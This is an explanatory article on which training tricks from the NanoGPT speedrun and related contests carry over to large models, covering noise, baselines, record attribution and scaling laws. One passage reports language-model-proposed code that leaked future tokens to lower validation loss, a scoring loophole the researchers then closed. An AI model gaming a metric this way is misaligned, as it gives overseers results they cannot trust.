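# Which Ideas from Small-Scale Training Speedruns and Automated-Research Benchmarks Transfer to Large Models

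## What a small training run can show about a large one

Speedruns in machine learning are public contests to train a fixed kind of model to a fixed quality in the least time or the fewest steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) until it reaches a set level of error on web text. They use eight H100 GPUs, the specialised chips on which such models run. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, set by three Yale students. Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), and its developers can afford to do it only once. Since 2024, the contests have produced many tricks for faster training, and AI agents now add more. Judging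 which of these tricks still work in large production models requires knowing what a small run measures and how it can mislead.

### Pretraining, loss and tuning

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. The model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers later use finetuning and reinforcement learning to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, says these later stages mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created.

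Researchers track pretraining by measuring how badly the model predicts text it was never trained on. This measure, the validation loss, is the average over all tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero if the model predicts every token correctly with certainty, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. The NanoGPT speedrun's target loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of e^3.28, or about 26.6, which means the model does about as well as if it were guessing among 27 equally likely tokens. Losses measured on different texts or with different tokenizers are not directly comparable, and some benchmarks report bits per byte of text to adjust for differences in tokenizers. Small differences in loss can matter a good deal. On OpenAI's own evaluation text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

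Loss matters mainly as a proxy for what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as they were trained on the same data. The relationship doesn't hold when the training data differ. Loss is therefore a fairly reliable way to score a contest in which every entry uses the same data.

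The weights change by way of the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how the loss would respond if that weight moved a little. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into actual changes. AdamW, the long-standing default, keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares, and at each step it replaces a weight *w* by

*w* − *η* · *m*/√*v* − *η* · *λ* · *w*

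The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √*v* evens out the step sizes between weights with large gradients and weights with small ones, and the last term shrinks every weight slightly. The learning rate *η*, the weight decay *λ* and the batch size (the amount of text per step) are hyperparameters, settings that someone has to choose before training starts. A learning rate that is too low wastes steps, while one that is too high makes the loss jump about or keeps it from coming down.

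Researchers try ideas on small runs first because large ones cost too much to repeat. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and developers usually raise both together, so a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of how to evaluate language models, describes testing ideas on small runs as "ubiquitous" in language model development, and adds that the results are not always reliable.

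Small training runs can predict the performance of a much larger one. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. That prediction covered a single training recipe, and choosing between two is harder. Lourie and colleagues tried this on an old question, whether the normalization layers of a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) should come before or after each layer's main computation. They trained some 1,500 models of 4 to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and concluded that normalization should come before, an answer that had taken the field nearly three years to reach. However, they knew the accepted answer in advance, and when they fitted a curve to each design and extended both beyond the sizes they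 had tested, the curves eventually favoured normalization after. Their evidence for the accepted answer was the fit close to the data and the greater difficulty of tuning the other design at every size.

### Speedup at equal loss

The speedup at equal loss is the compute that a baseline recipe needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute that a changed recipe needs. If the baseline takes 100 GPU-hours to reach a validation loss of 3.28 and the changed recipe takes 80, the speedup is 1.25. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses nearly the same quantity under the name "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, training a model to a given score on coding tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that frontier companies usually find multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes near 2, and occasionally near 10. A change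 that gives a 1.25 speedup in a small run would therefore be worth having if the speedup held up in a large one.

An optimizer's measured speedup depends on whether one counts tokens or time. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) count tokens because, they argue, newer optimizers add less than 10 percent to the computation per step when implemented well. An optimizer that needs 1.3 times fewer tokens but takes 10 percent longer per step is about 1.18 times faster in wall-clock time. They also warn against comparing unfinished runs, because most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the ranking of two optimizers can flip while that happens.

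### Record, replication, transfer and adoption

People often treat four different claims about a speedrun trick as one. The narrowest is a record, which means a complete training script met the target faster than the previous script. djdumpling's record beat its predecessor by 0.6 seconds, less than 1 percent. It combined a small learnable gate on attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) with a schedule 30 steps shorter. The gate was meant to make up for the missing steps. It may well have done so, but the record establishes only that the script with both changes was faster.

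Replication takes more work because other people have to run the recipe with and without the one change, at the same model size and with new random seeds, and find the gain again.

An idea transfers if it still gives a speedup at equal loss when model, data and compute are much larger and the recipes with and without it are both well tuned. Transfer is a matter of degree: a trick that gives a 1.3x speedup at 124 million parameters might give 1.1x at a billion and none at a hundred billion. König and colleagues insist that small runs alone can never settle whether a result extends to larger ones, so someone has to do some of the larger runs.

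Adoption means that a developer used the idea in a released large model, as happened with Muon, an optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. Adoption suggests that an idea transfers, since a developer with a lot of money at stake has presumably tested it first, but it does not measure how well the idea transfers. A new model usually differs from the last one in its data as well as its design, so, as König and colleagues point out, better results from newer models do not show that the new architecture caused them. A lack of adoption is even weaker evidence that an idea does not transfer, because companies keep many of their methods secret and a good trick may fit badly with an existing system.

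### How a small-scale gain can be unreal or local

König and colleagues borrow four criteria for judging an experiment from the social sciences: whether the estimate is statistically reliable, whether the supposed cause produced the effect, whether the effect extends to the setting of interest, and whether the experiment measured the right thing. The ways a speedrun gain can fail correspond fairly well to these criteria. Chance or a badly tuned baseline can make a gain appear where there is none. A benefit that depends on small scale or on a contest's rules is real in the setting where it was measured but doesn't extend to others.

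Two runs of the same training script usually end at different losses if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights and data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, produced nearly as much spread. For a 50-million-parameter model, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) attributes most of the uncertainty in the loss to the seed and little to the limited size of the validation set, so testing on more text would hardly reduce it. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little spread across five seeds at 111 million parameters, except at the highest learning rates.

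If a researcher tries 100 changes that have no effect and runs each once, with a standard deviation of 0.008, the luckiest change will on average seem to lower the loss by about 0.02. The gain would disappear with new seeds. To guard against this, the NanoGPT speedrun's rules, in the repository *modded nanogpt*, require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1 percent, that the average loss is 3.28 or lower. Prime Intellect, a company that ran AI agents on the contest's optimizer track, describes a similar noise floor there, meant to prevent "seed hacking". Such tests cover only the submitted runs and don't account for how many other ideas the contestant tried beforehand, and djdumpling's team had tried dozens.

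A new recipe can also look good because nobody tuned the old one properly. Wen and colleagues took a training recipe from the GPT-3 paper that several optimizer studies had used as their baseline, tuned only the learning rate, and made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Suppose a team tries thirty learning rates for its new optimizer, copies AdamW's from an old paper, and reports a 1.6-fold speedup. If tuning AdamW would have given a 1.5-fold speedup, the new optimizer adds a factor of only 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. Giving both optimizers identical settings doesn't solve the problem, because they may need different ones. The best weight decay for Lion, another optimizer, was about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. The problem is worse for small models, where a carelessly chosen baseline is more likely to be a bad one. When Lourie and colleagues drew hyperparameters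 at random, 7.9 percent of the draws came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

Even with many seeds and careful tuning, a gain may appear only in small or short runs. Suppose a better choice of starting weights saves 100 steps at the beginning of training, however long the run. That is nearly 7 percent of a 1,500-step run, enough for a record, but only 0.02 percent of a 500,000-step run, too little to notice. Some effects change sign. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent tuned image classifiers and found that mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points with a 5.8-million-parameter model and raised it by 0.77 points with a 22-million-parameter one. The task had also changed, from ten classes of image to a hundred,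 and the paper attributes the reversal to the number of classes, so model size may have had little to do with it.

A contest's rules can make a change look better than it is. If a contest counts training steps and ignores time, an optimizer that does twice as much computation per step but needs 10 percent fewer steps will win, even though each run uses 1.8 times as much compute. Measuring total compute would show that the change makes training less efficient. Rules can also leave loopholes in the scoring. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had language models propose improvements to a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Several times during development, the proposed code changed attention in a way that leaked future tokens, which lowered the loss because the model could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers closed the loophole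 by freezing the evaluation settings and making the model predict one token at a time.

### Agents that learn from small runs

This matters for automating AI research because an agent that proposes and tests ideas needs many runs, and only small runs use little enough compute. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, allows each search 100 experiments and scores every candidate on one GPU, with one fixed seed and at most 600 seconds of training. Researchers have also begun to train agents on small runs. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small language model to earn more reward per unit of time on NanoGPT and other tasks. Si and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that lowered the loss in 25-minute runs. By the end, 119 of every 128 proposals were one of two simple ideas, and they caution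 that the best ideas at this scale may not carry over to a larger one. If small runs favour tricks that fail in large models, training agents on small runs will teach them to propose more of those tricks. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) tries to address this by training agents to extrapolate from low-compute experiments to high-compute ones. Without such training, an agent may not account for a change in scale. For example, the agent that tuned image classifiers carried its old settings into the larger benchmark and rechecked them only after a human told it to.

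## How the speedruns work and where their gains came from

The NanoGPT speedrun began with a reproduction of GPT-2. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy trained the smallest version of the model with llm.c, his bare-bones training program, and reached a validation loss of about 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The run took 45 minutes on eight H100s and used 10 billion tokens. Keller Jordan then started an open contest to reach the same loss on the same hardware as quickly as possible, with Karpathy's run as the first record.

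### Rules and tracks

The contest's repository, *modded nanogpt*, has three rules. Contestants must not change the streams of training and validation tokens, though they may change the batch size, the sequence length and the design of attention. Their runs must average a loss of 3.28 or less over the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. They may not use certain extra compiler options, which save a few seconds of training but can make compilation take more than half an hour. They may change anything else, including the architecture.

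The first rule excludes some real improvements. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant finished in 2.77 by using a tokenizer that nearly halved the vocabulary, which saved a good deal of computation at the model's input and output. Jordan listed the run as notable but did not count it as a record, because a new tokenizer changes the tokens.

Under the second rule, the number of runs a script needs to pass the significance test depends on how far its average loss falls below the target. Suppose the losses of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.002. With an ordinary one-sided t-test at the 1 percent level, a script that averages 3.278 needs 9 runs to pass, and one that averages 3.279 needs 25. A contestant can therefore add a few training steps to get a safer margin, or use as few steps as possible and do more test runs. Jordan waives the test for entries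 that only make the software faster and leave the learning unchanged.

Scoring was looser at first. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, a variant of the contest code for another architecture, includes a copy of the rules from November 2024. Contestants then only had to reach 3.28, and Jordan advised them to aim for 3.278, apparently because he had tried to reproduce one entry and narrowly missed the target. The old rules also capped the model at 124 million active parameters, meaning those used to process any one token. By February 2025 the repository's list of rules no longer included the cap.

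Jordan also changed the timing rules. After the 21st record, he banned a compiler setting that had saved about 3 seconds and began timing the first ten training steps, which added 0.85 seconds. These changes raised the 21st record's time from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes with no change to the method, and a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the code runs on, raised it to 3.014. The next record, at 2.990 minutes, was slower than the original time of the record it beat, so differences of a percent or two between records far apart in the history mean very little.

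The contest has three tracks. The main one is the race with the 124-million-parameter model. The second uses a 350-million-parameter model, the size of GPT-2 Medium, and a target loss of 2.92, also taken from an llm.c run by Karpathy. In the third, the optimizer track, the model and data are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate schedule and the starting weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes Muon as the reference optimizer for this track and the starting point for most entries. The score is the number of training steps, with no limit on time. In May 2026, the best human entry needed 2,990 steps and an AI agent's entry needed 2,930.

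Jordan defends this format on the grounds that it is competitive. When researchers compare a new optimizer with a baseline they chose, nobody gains much by tuning the baseline better. In the speedrun, anyone who finds better settings for the current record sets a new one. This protects fairly well against weak baselines, at least after the first few months. It protects less well against overtuned recipes, whose settings fit one model size and one target so closely that they suit nothing else.

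### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

The table gives the main track's larger steps and its most recent ones.

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's llm.c reproduction |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, rotary position embeddings |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | New activation function, normalized attention inputs, zero starting weights for some layers, padded embeddings |
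| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 min | Newer version of PyTorch |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 min | Extra skip connections, momentum warmup, a cap on output scores |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, with much longer sequences |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | A bundle of attention and optimizer changes |
| 25 May 2025 | 2.98 min | Computation overlapped with communication between GPUs |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | The 77th record |
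| May 2026 | 81.2 s | Attention gate, 30 fewer steps |
| June 2026 | 77.34 s | Entry by an AI research system |

Contestants made most of the progress early. The first 20 records cut training time by a factor of 15 in under eight months, and the next 57 cut it by a further factor of 2.1 over another fourteen months. The largest single step, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes in October 2024, came from a bundle of small architectural changes. The first record to use Muon made training 1.26 times faster.

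Between January and May 2025 the record time barely changed. It then fell again through many small changes, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists them with a rough estimate of the time each one saved. Ten changes to the learning recipe together saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved about 9. No single change saved more than 4 seconds.

The June 2026 time comes from Wang (2026), who reported that a group called Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Recursive's run was 35 times faster than Karpathy's. A much larger drop, from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, or nearly sixfold, was reported in late October 2026. A reported time becomes a record only when the maintainers merge the code and run logs into the repository, where others can inspect them.

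The speedrun history also includes some early evidence on larger models. The 350-million-parameter (medium) track began with a llm.c baseline of 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the main track's recipe and finished in 29.3 minutes, about 12 times faster. The main track's speedup at the time was 15 times. So a recipe developed at 124 million parameters kept most of its advantage at nearly three times the size, though not all of its parts. Contestants had started computing the main track's output layer in 8-bit arithmetic that January, but the medium track's April 2025 record no longer used it. By then the medium track's time was down to 25.3 minutes, and later that month it reached 24.5.

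Jordan tested a larger size once, scaling the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible end to a passage, for $233 of computing. Karpathy's reproduction at that size had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the main track, the same month's recipe was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. The comparison is rough, since one ratio is based on a test score and the other on loss, but it suggests that the gain shrank with size while remaining substantial. Because it covers all the changes together, it doesn't show which ones produced the gain. Jordan thinks some methods in the speedrun are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

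### METR's classification of 77 records

A whole recipe can transfer even if nobody in the contest discovered any of it. Separating the contest's own ideas from borrowed ones requires tracing where each record's ideas came from. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published such a classification in April 2026, covering the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. One author reviewed the code change behind every record with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and labelled it by how deep the idea was and where it came from.

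| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Depth* | | |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | Muon |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unobvious use of one from another field | Bigram Hash Embedding, a lookup table for pairs of tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | A library upgrade or a changed setting | Newer version of PyTorch |
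| *Provenance* | | |
| Invented | The core idea began in the speedrun | Muon, Paired Head Attention |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Skip connections in the pattern of U-Net, an image model |
| Imported | A technique straight from a paper or library | The Flash Attention 3 library |

The arithmetic works because speedups multiply. Each record has a factor, the previous time divided by the new one. Multiplying all the factors cancels every time except the first and the last, which leaves 45/1.43, or about 31. One can then sort the factors by label and multiply within each group. METR gets 6.7 for imported ideas, 3.0 for adapted ones and 1.6 for invented ones, and

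6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 ≈ 32,

which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, imports account for 55 percent of the progress, adaptations for 32 percent and inventions for 14 percent. Sorted by depth, shallow and moderate changes together give about 21 of the 31-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything deeper.

METR counts only one invention, Muon, among the first 20 records and describes the rest as catching up with existing research. Karpathy had meant his baseline as a replication of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so contestants could add five years of published improvements. The best example may be FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently. A contestant switched the code to it in November 2024, shortly after its release, and cut the time by 30 percent. METR describes this contribution as essentially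 a migration to a sophisticated tool.

Later on, the contestants had to invent more themselves. A third of the records after the 20th, about 19, were inventions, but their combined effect was small. If Muon's first record accounts for a factor of 1.26 out of the 1.6, all the later inventions together account for about 1.27, or a little over 1 percent each. Gains were harder to get from these inventions than from the imports because the recipe was already fast when they were added.

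*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a second analysis of the same history, sorts the records by the part of the system they changed. Claude assigned each record to one category, and the author spot-checked the answers. Changes to the architecture contributed most. AI models also estimated how much arithmetic each record-setting run used. By these estimates, nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and running the same operations faster accounted for a factor of only about 1.1. This is encouraging for transfer, because a saving in arithmetic depends less on the particular machine. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the speedrun's gain is about 1.6-fold a year, close to the same author's earlier estimate for small models. On that view, the contest made several years' worth of the field's progress in its first few months.

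Many large models use rotary position embeddings, and so does the speedrun, but this is no evidence that a discovery from the speedrun transferred, because the contestants took the technique from the literature. Some ideas even went from large models to the speedrun. Jordan's own example of a trick unlikely to scale is logit softcapping, which compresses the model's output scores to keep them within a set limit. The contestants copied it from Gemma 2, a family of models that Google had already released with up to 27 billion parameters.

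When a published technique helps in the speedrun, the contest has replicated it against a strong baseline. Only the inventions, and whatever was new in the adaptations, can test whether ideas discovered in the speedrun transfer, and they provide much less evidence than all 77 records would. METR's depth labels don't fill this gap. METR includes wide adoption in its definition of a breakthrough, so using the labels to conclude that breakthroughs are the ideas that get adopted would be circular.

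### What a list of records hides

METR points out that a list of records contains only the ideas that worked. This makes it impossible to tell how often a promising idea succeeds, even at small scale. The agents' entry on the optimizer track is unusual because Prime Intellect published the search logs, which record about 10,000 runs. For most human records, nobody knows how many runs were tried or can judge how much luck contributed.

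Records also build on one another, so the speedup listed for a record depends on the earlier records as well as the new idea. Suppose a run takes 10 minutes, two tricks would each cut it to 8, and both together cut it to 7 because they partly fix the same weakness. Whichever trick is added first is credited with a 1.25x speedup, and the other with 1.14x.

The Bigram Hash Embedding record shows how hard it can be to credit a saving to one idea. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, reported a saving of 5.6 seconds in January 2026. About 5.1 seconds came from the embedding, and the other half second came from fixing a bug that an earlier record, Paired Head Attention, had introduced. The same entry also cut the run from 1,765 to 1,600 steps and lengthened the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. METR credits the whole saving to a single invention, and it gives Paired Head Attention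 a smaller factor than that idea would have had without the bug.

The effect is larger for Muon. The record of 4 October 2024 used a first version. A week later Jordan and a colleague improved it for a further speedup of 1.12 times, and the following week he spread its extra computation over the eight GPUs for another 1.16. METR counts only one invention among the first 20 records, so it must have classed both improvements as adapted or imported ideas. Counting them as inventions would raise the speedup credited to inventions from 1.6 to about 2.1 and lower the speedup from the rest from 20 to about 15.5. Borrowed ideas would still account for most of the gain. Some of Muon's credit arguably belongs outside the contest, since Jordan says that he worked out many of its details in an earlier speedrun on small images and that its core method came from a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker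 Newhouse.

A trick that once helped can become redundant or harmful after later changes, and contestants rarely have a reason to remove it. When Prime Intellect had an agent strip down its best optimizer recipe and retune some of the settings, the recipe got about 20 steps faster because some of its parts had been slowing it down. Anyone who uses a whole record script to train a larger model may be copying redundant or harmful parts too.

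Finally, each record gets one label, however many changes it contains. The January 2025 record that first broke three minutes combined at least five changes by six contributors. Both analyses relied on Claude to classify such records, so their agreement would not be fully independent evidence. The broad split between borrowed and invented ideas is large enough to hold even if many labels are wrong, but that many errors could erase a difference of a few percent between two categories.

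### Contests that reward something else

The speedrun rewards reaching a low loss quickly on fixed data. Two newer contests use different criteria, so different kinds of ideas win.

Karpathy's nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot from scratch, has a leaderboard for the "time to GPT-2". Contestants again use eight H100s, but they must match the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's January 2026 announcement that he could beat this in 3.04 hours for about $73. In 2019, OpenAI needed a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips to train GPT-2, at a cost of roughly $43,000. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits the difference to better hardware, software, algorithms and data.

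According to Karpathy, many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun. Nanochat is therefore a modest test of transfer, since its January run took more than a hundred times as long as the speedrun's March 2026 record on the same type of machine. *Leaderboard and optimization*, a guide to nanochat's contest, says that the contest accepts only principled changes and tells contestants to try them on models of different depths, such as 24 and 26 layers. That range is narrow, but it should rule out settings that work at only one size.

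Unlike the speedrun, this leaderboard also lets contestants change the training data. In March 2026 a switch to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a larger gain than either of the two previous entries. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), an AI-generated log from June, gives the record as 1.65 hours. Scoring models on tests has a drawback, because test scores and loss don't always improve together. Between the two entries of February 2026, the CORE score rose from 0.2578 to 0.2602 while the validation loss, in bits per byte, got slightly worse. A small gain on this leaderboard may therefore reflect a better fit to the 22 tests, or chance, with no improvement in predicting text.

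Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) limits training data instead of rewarding speed. Contestants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, which they may repeat as often as they like, and the lowest validation loss wins. Three tracks limit the run to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100s. The fourth is nearly unlimited, with an initial ceiling of 64 H100s for a week. Q Labs argues that making speed the main constraint filters out methods that learn more from the same text but take longer. It expects data to become the bottleneck for large models, because compute grows faster than the supply of text.

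The winning recipes are very different from the speedrun's. Q Labs started with a model of 2.7 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of the speedrun's, and it needed very heavy regularization, meaning measures that keep a model from memorizing its training text. Without these measures, a model half the size did better. On the unlimited track, contestants train many models and average their predictions. By March 2026, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total performed as well as a standard model would if trained on ten times as much text. The April 2026 record lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.001 but used about 350 times the GPU time of the first baseline, far too much for a speedrun.

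A few ideas do well in both settings. Muon beat AdamW and two other optimizers in Q Labs' tests, and Slowrun contestants also gained from U-Net skip connections, which the speedrun had used since November 2024. An idea that helps both with limited time and with limited text is less likely to be an artifact of either contest's scoring. Other choices differed between the contests. The speedrun gained from value embeddings, extra tables of learned numbers that feed into attention, but Slowrun contestants lowered the loss by replacing the tables with values computed from the model's input. They also gained from SwiGLU, an activation function that lengthened the run from about 47 to 52 minutes. The extra minutes didn't count against them on Slowrun's one-hour track, but a speedrunner would have had to offset them by training for fewer steps. Q Labs leaves open whether its winning techniques will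 work at a larger scale.

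## Why a gain can grow, shrink or reverse with scale

A speedrun record compares two recipes at one model size. Judging whether the faster recipe would stay ahead with a million times more compute requires knowing how each recipe's loss falls as compute grows. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They can then use these formulas to calculate the speedup at equal loss for any scale.

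### From a scaling law to a speedup

The most widely used law predicts the validation loss *L* of a well-tuned model with *N* parameters after training on *D* tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly these losses shrink, and *A* and *B* set their size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the best-known values, from the 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss due to model size by 21 percent.

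Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), so with a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where

*a* · *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* · *B*/*D*^*b*

At this point, making the model 1 percent larger would help exactly as much as training on 1 percent more tokens. Lourie and colleagues show in an appendix that the best *N* and the best *D* are then both powers of *C*. Putting them back into the law gives its compute-optimal form:

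*L* − *E* = *k* · *C*^(−*g*), where *g* = *ab*/(*a* + *b*)

The constant *k* combines *A*, *B* and the two exponents. The Chinchilla values give *g* = 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.154.

Suppose an idea lowers *k* to *k′* and leaves *g* alone. If the baseline needs compute *C* to reach a given loss and the changed recipe needs *C′*, then *k* · *C*^(−*g*) = *k′* · *C′*^(−*g*), and the speedup is

*C*/*C′* = (*k*/*k′*)^(1/*g*)

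The right-hand side doesn't depend on the amount of compute, so the speedup is the same at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* depicts this case as a parallel shift of the curve relating compute to capability.

If the idea also changes *g*, the slope of the curve changes and the speedup varies with scale. Let *r* be the changed recipe's compute, as a multiple of the compute in the small run that first tested the idea. In that small run the idea multiplies the loss above *E* by *c*, and it changes the exponent from *g* to *g* + *d*. Setting the two losses equal again gives

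speedup = *c*^(−1/*g*) · *r*^(*d*/*g*)

The factor *c*^(−1/*g*) is the speedup in the small run. The other factor starts at 1, then grows with scale if *d* is positive and shrinks if *d* is negative.

### A 3 percent gain that disappears

In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) summarizes, loss falls as *C*^(−0.050). Because loss falls so slowly with compute, matching even a small improvement in loss takes a lot more compute. With the exponent *g* = 0.05, an idea that cuts the coefficient *k* by 3 percent gives a speedup of (1/0.97)^20, or about 1.84.

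That figure is on the high side because Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss, including *E*. Fits that subtract *E* give larger exponents, and so smaller speedups for the same 3 percent. The speedup is 1.22 with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, and 1.39 with the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. In these fits, the 3 percent is also a smaller change in total loss, since it applies only to the part above *E*.

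Now suppose the idea also worsens *g* by 0.003, from 0.05 to 0.047. With equal compute, the changed recipe's loss is 0.97 · *r*^0.003 times the baseline's. The advantage is gone when this product reaches 1, at *r* = (1/0.97)^(1/0.003), or about 26,000. This crossover doesn't depend on the starting value of *g*, so it would be the same with the larger exponents.

A trillion-parameter model is well past that point. Karpathy's original baseline for the speedrun used about 6 × 124 million parameters × 10 billion tokens = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Recent records are more than 30 times faster, almost entirely because they do less arithmetic, so 10^18 is a fair round figure for the contest as a whole. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24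 FLOP, which is 3 million times the speedrun's compute.

The table shows the speedup from the same 3 percent idea, with *g* = 0.05, for several changes in the exponent.

| Change in *g* | Speedrun compute | 1,000 times more | 26,000 times more | 3 million times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.003 | 1.84 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 4.50 |
| 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| −0.001 | 1.84 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
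| −0.003 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A speedup of 0.75 means the changed recipe needs a third more compute than the baseline. The column for 1,000 times more compute corresponds to a model of about 3 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is a large experiment for most research groups. A test at that size would still show a speedup of 1.22, and many people would conclude the idea transfers.

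Ideas that would help large models can also fail in small-scale contests. An idea that raises the loss by 3 percent in the small run but improves *g* by 0.003 has a speedup of 0.55 at that scale, so no speedrunner would keep it. With 3 million times more compute, its speedup is about 1.4.

Data filtering may be a real case of reversal. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper that found that filtering the training text helps when compute is low but does worse as compute grows, until not filtering is best.

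### How a speedrun differs from a production run

The calculation assumes that each recipe follows one smooth curve across six orders of magnitude. Several things that change over that range could bend the curve for a particular trick.

One reason a gain can shrink is that the vocabulary takes up a smaller share of a larger model. A language model stores a row of learned numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In the speedrun's model this table has 50,304 rows of 768 numbers, or 38.6 million weights, which is 31 percent of the model's 124 million. Kimi K2's table has about 160,000 rows of 7,168 numbers, or 1.15 billion weights, which is about 0.1 percent of its trillion. The output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, has the same dimensions. Judging by the parameters each model uses per token, this layer accounts for roughly 31 percent of the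 arithmetic in the small model and under 4 percent in Kimi K2. Doubling its speed would therefore shorten the small run by about 15 percent and the large one by less than 2 percent.

A production run takes more than a hundred times as many steps as a speedrun, so problems that build up slowly, such as weights that keep growing, may never show up in the speedrun.

Larger runs also use larger batches, which make the gradients less noisy and can change which optimizer works best. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, at batch sizes above 128. Yet they cite another study in which SGD, with the right settings, performed almost as well as Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on.

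Instability matters more in a large run because a failure wastes more time and compute. A contestant whose 77-second run goes wrong can start again, but a developer can lose days of work on thousands of GPUs. Large developers therefore have reason to use methods that keep training stable, even if those methods save little compute. Gundlach and colleagues put learning rate schedules and RMSNorm, a simple normalization layer, in this group. A contest that scores only speed undervalues such methods.

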